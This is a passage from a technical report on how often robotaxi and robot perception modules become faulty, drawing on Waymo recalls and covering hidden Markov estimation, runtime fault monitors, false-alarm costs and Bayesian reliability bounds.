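Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, recalled its driving software several times between December 2025 and November 2026. Such recalls usually involve a software update or a restriction on where the cars may drive. According to the official descriptions, recognition was a possible cause in some cases and an unlikely one in others.

| Recall | Vehicles or systems | What went wrong | Is perception named? |
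|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Not compared here | Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus moved off too early | No |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | A car detected deep water and drove on slowly | No, the car detected the water |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway construction zones | As one of two possible causes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | Yes, together with a failure to avoid the lanes |

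NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the school-bus case. The cars were already responding to the bus, which suggests that they had detected it at first, though they may have lost track of its lights or stop arm later. The flood case is clearer because the error came after the perception system had detected the hazard. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that its car detected potentially impassable water on a 40 mph road and continued at reduced speed.

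The evidence is mixed on whether a perception failure led to the June recall. Six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs in April without recognising them, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes on a single day in May. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the May events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The report's field for the cause is empty. The remedy changed both recognition and priorities, so it doesn't show which was at fault. NHTSA (2026) classified the component only as self-driving software in its acknowledgement of the recall.

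The June report includes a sequence of dates that resembles the logging list. Seven cars made the error on 18 May, Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May, and freeway service began to resume on 25 June. The interruption lasted 37 days because Waymo had to write and test a new version of the software, whereas a reset in the 2025 reliability model takes half a second.

The new version did not end the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, and three more on 9 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes an official description of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes the quotation to California's Department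 of Motor Vehicles, but his link leads to the federal recall filing.

California banned Waymo from its freeways because its cars' repeated entries into active construction zones were dangerous, according to the department's spokesperson, quoted by Rivers. The stated reason does not mention perception. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It filed a second recall the same day, which *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes as a problem with manual traffic control. The cars did not stay stopped when police directed them by hand. This failure, too, could result from misreading the gesture or from responding wrongly to it.

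None of these reports gives the state of a perception module. When seven cars with the same software make the same mistake in one day, a shared weakness in the design is the most likely explanation, and much more likely than seven modules becoming corrupted separately.

### Which problems belong in the compromised state

Field reports rarely show whether a module was faulty or was healthy but handled the scene badly. The difference matters because a reset can help only if the module was faulty.

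| Problem | State | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted memory or accumulated software errors | Compromised | A reload |
| Dirty or misaligned sensor | Compromised, if the module includes its sensor | Cleaning or recalibration |
| Update that makes perception worse | Compromised in every car that installs it | The previous version or a new one |
| Glare, fog or airborne dust | Healthy | Better visibility |
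| Unusual cones or signs that the design handles badly | Healthy | New software |

Going by the official documents, the Tesla crashes belong in the fourth row. Any recognition errors in the Waymo cases belong in the fifth, unless an update introduced them. Reloading from a safe copy would not have prevented any of these failures. The field record contains no documented case of the kind of failure that scheduled resets are meant to fix. This doesn't show that memory faults are rare, because a brief fault that a restart clears would leave little for an investigator to find.

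Dust in the air and dust on the lens can produce the same blurred image, but the first is a condition of the scene and the second is a sensor fault that remains after the air clears. To distinguish them, a log would need to record the state of the lens as well as the error rate.

Bad updates matter especially in systems with several modules, because an update that reaches all of them compromises them together, as a flaw in a shared framework would. The stored safe copy would contain the same flaw. Tesla's internal documents use "regressions" as a performance measure. In software engineering, a regression usually means that a new version does something worse than the old one. NHTSA asked Tesla to define the term and to supply comparisons between software versions, which could give the first field data on how often updates damage perception.

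The Waymo recall reports and Tesla investigation documents contain no incident attributed to an attacker, and there is no well-documented public case of someone maliciously altering a deployed car's perception software. Protesters in San Francisco interfered with robotaxis more simply in 2023, immobilising them by placing traffic cones on their hoods. The effect was closer to the non-operational state than to the compromised one, and it ended when somebody removed the cone.

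The lack of confirmed attacks is weak evidence that they don't happen. False laser signals leave no trace on the road, and without the raw sensor data an investigator would see only that the car missed an object. The recall form also has no field for deliberate interference. For now, a three-state model has to assume a rate of attack.

### Why few crashes say little about module states

Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers repeats in his report on the recalls. A low crash rate is good evidence about the safety of the whole service, but it can't be used to work out how often the modules are compromised, because many combinations of module states produce the same number of crashes.

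The table shows three invented fleets that each drive 100 million miles. With healthy modules, all of them crash once per ten million miles.

| Share of miles with a compromised module | Crashes per million miles when compromised | Total crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 20 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 100.1 | 20 |

In the first fleet, modules are often compromised but the rest of the car compensates well, so the priority is to reduce how often compromise happens. The third fleet needs better protection when a module is compromised, which is rare but very dangerous. A billion miles would produce about 200 crashes in each fleet, so crash counts would still not distinguish the fleets. An analyst would need to know the modules' states, at least at the time of each crash and for a sample of ordinary miles.

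A perception error may also be missing from the crash count because something else prevented the crash. A second sensor may detect what the first one missed, the planner may already be braking for another reason, or another driver may move out of the way. The operator's restrictions can also prevent crashes. After the flood incident, Waymo excluded times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, which should reduce crashes even if the software responds to water as before.

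Individual crash reports are unlikely to show what condition a detector was in a few seconds before a crash, because some lack even more basic information. Jäger and colleagues found 21 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in California between March 2022 and February 2024, and judged the Waymo car to be at fault in five. Some reports lacked details such as speed, and the researchers had to calculate three versions of their result because they could not tell how serious some of the collisions were.

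### Ground robots and drones

Robotics researchers began publishing times between failures before car companies did, but mostly for machines without learned perception. In *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (2005), Carlson and Murphy combined ten studies of ground robots in search and rescue or military use. The robots averaged only 6 to 20 hours between failures. In one study, half the failures came from moving parts, such as tracks and arms, and in another, 54 percent came from the control system.

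These figures are old, and they do not measure the mean time to compromise. People steered many of the robots by watching video, so they did most of the perceiving themselves. Someone could also notice most of the failures because the robot stopped or behaved wrongly, so these failures correspond more closely to the non-operational state than to the compromised state.

The STRANDS project, which Hawes and colleagues described in 2017, is closer to modern service robots. Its robots patrolled offices and worked in a care home for a combined 104 days and covered 116 kilometres. The researchers measured how long a robot could run before it failed unrecoverably or needed unplanned help from an expert. This measure is useful for maintaining a robot, but it leaves out periods when the robot kept working with poor perception. If a robot mislocated a table for an hour and then recovered, its measured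 lifetime would not change.

Older drone statistics have a similar limitation. A 2003 reliability study by the US Department of Defense divided failures into propulsion, flight control, communications, human error and miscellaneous. It had no category for perception, which was reasonable for aircraft that people flew remotely. Jamming and false satellite signals have since disrupted many drones in war zones, but they interfere with the drone's position estimate rather than with a module that recognises objects.

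Public data on warehouse and delivery robots is even scarcer. The federal crash order and California's testing programmes cover road vehicles, so neither applies to a warehouse robot that misreads a shelf. A useful field study would report each robot's running hours and count perception faults separately. It would also record whether cleaning, a restart or a software update fixed each problem, since the fix often indicates the type of fault.

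### Data that exist but stay private

The companies probably already have some of the missing entries. NHTSA asked Tesla for every alert about degraded visibility on trips that ended in the crashes under investigation, including alerts the driver never sees. It also asked for video, internal vehicle messages and the software's planned path. In a separate FSD investigation, NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla six more weeks to provide some answers because of the volume of data.

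Tesla can request confidential treatment for any part of its response that it considers business information, and the public then receives a redacted version. Detection times and error counts are likely candidates, since competitors could learn from them. Waymo owns all the vehicles in its recalls and knows which software each one runs, but its public recall reports give only totals and a few dates.

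Other data are missing because nobody linked collision reports to disengagement reports. Jäger and colleagues note that some California collision reports lack the vehicle's identification number, so analysts can't check whether a car that crashed had previously disengaged because of a perception problem. Analysts could check this if both reports gave the vehicle number and software version, and the operator wouldn't have to reveal how its detector works. To estimate the time to compromise, the operator would also have to test modules that appear to be working, for example by running a clean copy on the same stored frames and comparing the outputs.

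## Estimating the rates when the compromised state cannot be seen

Even complete logs would not show when a module became compromised. An analyst has to infer it from the module's outputs, which is difficult because healthy modules also make mistakes.

### How many outputs it takes to tell the states apart

Suppose a healthy module is wrong with probability 0.06 and a compromised one with probability 0.24, close to the traffic-sign figures. A wrong output is then four times as likely from a compromised module, and a correct output is 0.8085 times as likely (0.76/0.94). If the outputs are independent, these factors multiply. After w wrong and r correct outputs, the likelihood ratio in favour of "compromised" is

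4^w × 0.8085^r

Four wrong outputs in 20 give a likelihood ratio of about 8.5 in favor of the compromised state. If the module was equally likely to be healthy or compromised beforehand, the probability that it is compromised rises to 90 percent. But a single module that is reset every 300 seconds is compromised only 9 percent of the time, and the same outputs raise that probability to 46 percent.

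A test that misclassifies at most 5 percent of modules in either state needs 41 labelled outputs, which are outputs that someone has checked against the correct answer. It classifies a module as compromised if six or more are wrong. An analyst who updates the ratio after every output can often stop sooner. Starting from even odds, it takes roughly 20 outputs on average from a compromised module to reach odds of 19 to 1 that it is compromised, and about 26 from a healthy module to reach odds of 19 to 1 that it is healthy.

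At ten frames per second, a camera delivers 41 outputs in about four seconds, but consecutive video frames are not independent. The formula gives a ratio of 1,024 for five wrong frames in a row. If one dirty sign caused all five errors, though, together they are only slightly stronger evidence than a single error, which has a ratio of 4. Suppose the correlation between errors is 0.9 for adjacent frames and is multiplied by 0.9 for each additional frame between them. Nineteen frames then provide about as much information as one independent output, and the test takes 78 seconds. With a correlation of 0.98, the test takes almost seven minutes, so if the module is reset every 300 seconds, a reset will occur before the test is finished.

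The error rate of a healthy detector also depends on the scene. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) counts a detector's whole output as wrong if it contains one missed object or one false detection. If a detector has a 1 percent chance of missing each object, independently of the others, it is wrong on 6 percent of frames with six objects and 24 percent of frames with 27. This measure therefore cannot distinguish a detector that has become compromised from a healthy one that has moved from a quiet street to a crowded one.

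### Hidden Markov models

The overall error rate is not enough to determine how often a module is compromised. A rate of 15 percent fits a module that is healthy half the time and compromised the other half, with error rates of 6 and 24 percent. It also fits a module that is compromised only a tenth of the time, with error rates of 6 percent when healthy and 96 percent when compromised. The errors cluster differently over time in the two cases, and a hidden Markov model uses that information.

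*Recent advances in data-driven methods for degradation modelling across applications* (2025) defines a hidden Markov model by the probability of starting in each state, the probabilities of moving between states, and the distribution of observations in each state. For a perception module, the hidden states are healthy and compromised, and the observations are correct and wrong outputs. The non-operational state does not have to be inferred because the system detects it.

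Updating the probability that a module is compromised takes two steps. The first adds the chance that the module has become compromised since the last output, and the second applies the likelihood ratio for the new output. Suppose an independent labelled output arrives every ten seconds and the mean time to compromise is 1,523 seconds. A healthy module then has a 0.65 percent chance of becoming compromised between outputs. Starting from 5 percent, one wrong output raises the probability to 19 percent and a second raises it to 50 percent. A correct output then lowers it to 45 percent.

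This calculation assumes that the rates are known. Analysts commonly estimate them with the Baum–Welch algorithm, which starts from a guess, calculates how probable each state was at each moment, and uses those probabilities to improve the guess. The new estimate of the mean time to compromise is the expected number of healthy hours divided by the expected number of compromises. The algorithm repeats this process until the estimates barely change.

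Estimating the rates requires a long record with many compromises. With 100 compromises, the estimated average time to a compromise is accurate to about 20 percent, even if the analyst could see every change of state. At the 2025 values, 100 cycles without scheduled resets take 85 hours. If a compromise occurs on average once every 1,000 healthy hours, recording 100 of them takes about 100,000 healthy hours.

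Engineers already use this approach for machines. *Hidden Markov Model-Based Remaining Useful Life Estimation of Rolling Bearings* (2026) models bearings as healthy, degraded or critical before they visibly fail, and infers the state from vibration. In *Hidden Markov Model for the detection of a degraded operating mode* (2012), Baysse, Gégout-Petit and colleagues use the cooling system's cool-down time to estimate whether optical equipment made by Thales has degraded. They tested the method on simulated data. Vibration and cool-down time can be measured directly, but scoring a perception output requires knowing what was on the road.

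The standard model also assumes that observations are independent once the state is known, but video frames are not. If the model is fitted to ordinary driving, it might classify every patch of fog as a compromised state. Recording the weather and the number of objects would help. *Health Assessment and Prognostics Based on Higher Order Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2020) applies a hidden semi-Markov model to aircraft engines. Such a model does not assume that the time spent in each state is exponentially distributed.

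### What can stand in for labels

The simplest substitute is a set of stored images with known answers. Running 41 of them at ten frames per second takes about four seconds, but a reset takes half a second under the 2025 model's assumptions, so resetting the module without testing it would be quicker. Comparing a module's exact outputs with those of a clean copy should need far fewer images, because a corrupted weight can shift a bounding box or a confidence score without making the answer wrong.

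The system can observe disagreement between modules without extra work. If two healthy modules and one compromised module make independent errors, the compromised one is the only one wrong on 21 percent of inputs, and each healthy one on 4 percent. When exactly one module is wrong, it is the compromised one about 71 percent of the time. Resetting the most recently outvoted module would therefore target the compromised one slightly more often than the two-thirds chance that Wen and colleagues assumed in their driving simulation. If two compromised modules give the same wrong answer, however, this rule resets the healthy one.

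Disagreement can also be used to estimate error rates. Berk et al. (2018) outline a statistical method that uses overlapping sensors and needs no reference truth. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* proposes a similar procedure for field tests. In a simple version for yes-or-no questions, two equally good detectors with independent errors disagree on a share d of cases, and their error rate is

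e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

Two detectors that each have an error rate of 6 percent disagree on 11.3 percent of cases if their errors are independent. If they share errors with an α of 0.37, they disagree on only 7.6 percent, so the formula underestimates their error rate at 3.9 percent.

Consistency checks extend the comparison to different sensors and moments. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2021) describes four kinds. They test whether a module's input lies in a plausible range, whether two modules agree, whether a combined estimate fits the data used to compute it, and whether results change plausibly over time. For example, a car that appears 30 metres away in one frame should not appear 60 metres away in the next.

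Other monitors look for unfamiliar input. *Addressing Complexity and Intelligence in Systems Dependability Evaluation* (Aslansefat, 2023) uses statistical distances to measure how far current data have drifted from the training data. But *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) notes that unfamiliar input is not always dangerous and familiar input is not always safe. It recommends judging monitors by whether they catch wrong predictions. A monitor that examines only the input also can't detect state C when the cause is a corrupted weight, because the corruption leaves the input unchanged.

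### Finding the faulty module

In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) give the most detailed method for tracing a fault to a module. They applied it to Apollo's obstacle detection in a simulator. The system has separate detectors for camera, lidar and radar, and a fourth module that combines their results. For each of the six pairs of modules, three tests check whether the two modules report the same number of obstacles, agree on their positions to within 2.5 metres and give them the same labels.

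A failed test shows that something is wrong but not which module is at fault. If the camera disagrees with both lidar and radar, and those two agree, the camera is probably faulty. The researchers represent these relationships as a factor graph, a network of probabilities learned from simulated examples, and search for the combination of faults that best explains all 18 test results.

This method correctly judged whether a fault was present for 96.7 percent of the possible output faults and 83.0 percent of the possible module faults. It found 67 percent of the active faults, and 85 percent of the faults it reported were real. A simple rule that always attributes faults to the less trusted sensor was slightly more accurate on modules, at 85.6 percent. When the task was only to detect whether anything was wrong, raising an alarm after any failed test was correct 89 percent of the time, compared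 with 77 percent for the factor graph.

In a new scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it and the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm. Over ten runs, the alarm came 7.5 seconds before the collision on average, and the car needed about one second to stop. There were no false alarms. For a few metres, however, the deer was outside the radar's view and the camera and lidar both missed it, so every test passed and the alarm stopped.

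The method is also guaranteed to identify up to five simultaneous faults if every test reliably reports a fault, up to three if a test can miss a case in which everything it checks has failed, and none under the weakest assumptions. The deer example also shows a limit for three-state models. A camera detector that fails to recognise deer can still be healthy, so the alarm identifies a wrong output rather than a compromised module.

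### How well recent monitors work

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tests a monitor that checks the activity of a lidar detector's network layers, summarised over several frames, for signs that the detector has missed an object. When the monitor had to catch 95 percent of the frames with a missed object, using four frames instead of one reduced the false-alarm rate from 82 to 76 percent. When it had to catch only half, the false-alarm rate was 24 percent. About 15 percent of the test frames contained a miss, so at that setting only 27 percent of alarms were correct.

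Such alarms are weak evidence of compromise. With p = 0.06 and p′ = 0.24, a monitor set to catch half the errors would raise an alarm on 25 percent of frames from a healthy module and 30 percent from a compromised one. Telling the two modules apart from these alarms would take about 1,000 independent frames, compared with 41 labelled frames. This assumes that the monitor works equally well on a damaged network, which Yatbaz and colleagues did not test.

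The monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) did much better, detecting 29 of 31 silent failures with no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. With only 31 failures, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 79 to 99 percent. The paper attributes the two misses to a gap in the monitor's specification, so more of the same checks would not have caught them. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines a monitor that detects disagreement between perception models with one that detects unfamiliar scenes, but its first evaluation was only qualitative.

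Even a modest false-alarm rate can outweigh the benefit of catching failures. *RESCUE* (2026) compared the losses from unnecessary interventions with the savings from stopping failed robot tasks early. One monitor caught 88 percent of failures but raised false alarms on 7.25 percent of successful runs, well above the 1.01 percent at which the losses would cancel the savings. For a second robot-control model, the limit was 0.45 percent and the actual rate 7.04 percent. For perception modules, the harm from a false alarm depends mainly on how long a restart takes.

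### Adding detection and false alarms to the model

A monitor adds two transitions to the three-state model. A detected compromise takes the module offline for a restart, and so does a false alarm while it is healthy. Let τ be the average time the monitor needs to detect a compromise and F the average healthy time between false alarms. With m_H, m_C and m_N as before, the shares of time in the three states have the ratio

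healthy : compromised : non-operational = 1 : (1/m_H) / (1/m_C + 1/τ) : m_N × (1/m_H + 1/F)

A shorter τ reduces the compromised share, and a shorter F raises the non-operational share. The table uses the 2025 inputs for one module without scheduled resets. It covers restarts of 0.5 seconds and of 3.7 seconds, the time Lucchetti and colleagues measured for Apollo.

| Detection time | False alarms | Time compromised | Reliability, 0.5 s restart | Reliability, 3.7 s restart |
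|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | 50% | 0.848 | 0.847 |
| 300 s | None | 14% | 0.912 | 0.910 |
| 20 s | None | 1.3% | 0.935 | 0.933 |
| 20 s | Every 1,000 s | 1.3% | 0.934 | 0.929 |
| 20 s | Every 40 s | About 1% | 0.923 | 0.855 |

A permanently healthy module has a reliability of 0.937, so detection within 20 seconds recovers nearly all of the loss. With half-second restarts, the module can tolerate a false alarm every 40 seconds. With 3.7-second restarts, the monitor is worse than a scheduled reset every 300 seconds if false alarms come more often than about every 150 seconds. To match the scheduled reset, a detector that processes ten frames per second would have to raise no more than about one false alarm per 1,500 frames.

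An average detection time can leave out compromises that the monitor never detects. If the monitor finds 90 percent of compromises in 20 seconds and the rest last until the module crashes, the module is compromised 10 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent if the monitor found them all in 20 seconds. Scheduled resets are still useful alongside a good monitor because they also end the compromises it misses.

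### When nothing has happened yet

When compromises are rare, a test may end without one. If they occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of none occurring in t hours is e^(−λt), which falls to 5 percent when λt is about 3. After t hours without a compromise, the 95 percent upper bound on λ is therefore about 3/t.

To support a mean time to compromise of at least 1,000 hours, a module has to run for 3,000 hours without a compromise. If one compromise occurs, it has to run for about 4,740 hours in total. A hundred vehicles could collect the 3,000 hours by running for 30 hours each, provided they all have the same constant rate of compromise. The published models assume a mean time to compromise of 1,523 seconds, which 76 minutes without a compromise would rule out.

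These figures hold only if the test would reveal every compromise. If the monitor detects only half, 3,000 hours without an alarm support a mean time of 500 hours. The same rule applies to false alarms, so zero in 100 scenarios gives an upper bound of 3 percent. *Taming Silent Failures* reports 3.6 percent, which matches the upper end of a two-sided 95 percent interval. If each scenario lasted a minute, even the 3 percent bound would allow almost two false alarms per hour.

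### Using earlier evidence cautiously

Something is already known about a module before its road test, because its developers have tested it and may have experience with similar ones. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires expressing this knowledge as a full probability distribution for the unknown rate, which is hard to justify. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few statements about the rate and uses the least favourable distribution that fits them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applied this approach to autonomous vehicles with a constant failure rate, including cases with a few failures.

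Suppose engineers are 90 percent confident that a module becomes compromised at most once in 10,000 hours, and they want to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. In the worst case, the rate is exactly one in 10,000 with probability 0.9 and just above one in 1,000 with probability 0.1. After t hours without a compromise, the odds in favour of the claim are

9 × e^(0.0009t)

These odds reach 19 to 1, or 95 percent confidence, after 830 hours instead of 3,000. If the engineers begin with only 50 percent confidence, they need about 3,270 hours, so the saving depends entirely on how well they can justify starting at 90 percent.

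Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects that a single average rate hides differences between driving conditions. In his invented example, five cars drive 500 miles in five kinds of conditions without an accident. The estimated risk falls in each kind, but the share of driving in the most dangerous conditions, as estimated from all the data, rises from 10 to 23 percent. As a result, the expected accident rate calculated from his inputs increases from 2.3 to 2.5 per 1,000 miles.

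Popov also compares confidence in a target of at most one accident per 1,000 miles. Conservative inference leaves this confidence at its starting value of 2.8 percent, while the model with five conditions lowers it to 2.3 percent, so conservative inference is the more optimistic method here. With two accidents, conservative inference lowers confidence to about one in a million, which Popov considers too extreme to be useful.

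The increase in risk depends on treating the test miles as a sample of future driving. If a company deliberately tests on difficult roads, its customers will not necessarily drive there more often. Popov's broader objection still stands, since 3,000 hours without a compromise are weak evidence about city driving if only 300 of them were in cities. The upper bound from those 300 hours is one compromise per 100 hours.

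Salako and Muhammad (2026) reply in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that conservative inference is conservative only for a given model and set of evidence. They argue that Popov's conservative calculation would have been conservative there too if it had included the driving conditions. When a detail is missing from the records, they recommend calculating the result for every possibility and using the lowest.

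The paper's example is a safety monitor that can raise false alarms or miss dangers. If the records don't distinguish these two errors, confidence can recover after one failure. If the records do distinguish them, and the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor would almost never make the kind of error that occurred, one failure reduces the conservative confidence to zero and no amount of later success restores it.

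Salako and Muhammad also drop the assumption that successive outcomes are independent. Without that assumption, confidence rises at first as failure-free operation accumulates, but eventually falls, because a very long run without failures can mean that the system has stayed in easy conditions, where even unreliable software succeeds.

### Rates that change

A software update can add or remove vulnerabilities, so hours collected with the old version don't count fully for the new one. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the time between significant updates. A robot that runs eight hours a day and receives a new version every 30 days collects 240 hours per version. If no compromise occurs in those 240 hours, they support a mean time to compromise of only 80 hours.

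Discarding all earlier evidence would be wasteful. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much of it carries over when engineers are 90 percent confident that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving, and 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off as they add more winter data. The software stays the same in this example, and they leave software updates to future work.

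Attackers change the rate in a less predictable way. A fleet may run for years without a compromise and then face many in a week because someone has published a working exploit. The earlier operating hours barely help predict the rate in that week. Hours from different vehicles also aren't independent evidence, since the same exploit works on every car with the same software. Popov lists malicious actors among the "unknown unknowns" of vehicle safety.

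An attacker can also adapt to the monitor by keeping a compromised module's error rate low. A rate of 8 percent instead of 24 raises the number of labelled outputs needed for detection from 41 to about 1,750.

A compromise rate averaged over quiet and dangerous periods is misleading. If a vehicle runs continuously for a year, with no compromises for eleven months and one every ten hours in the twelfth, the average is one every 120 hours, which matches neither period. A model could use one rate for ordinary operation and another for the time between when an exploit appears and when it is fixed. The operator can use past updates to estimate how long a fix will take, but cannot estimate when the next exploit will appear.
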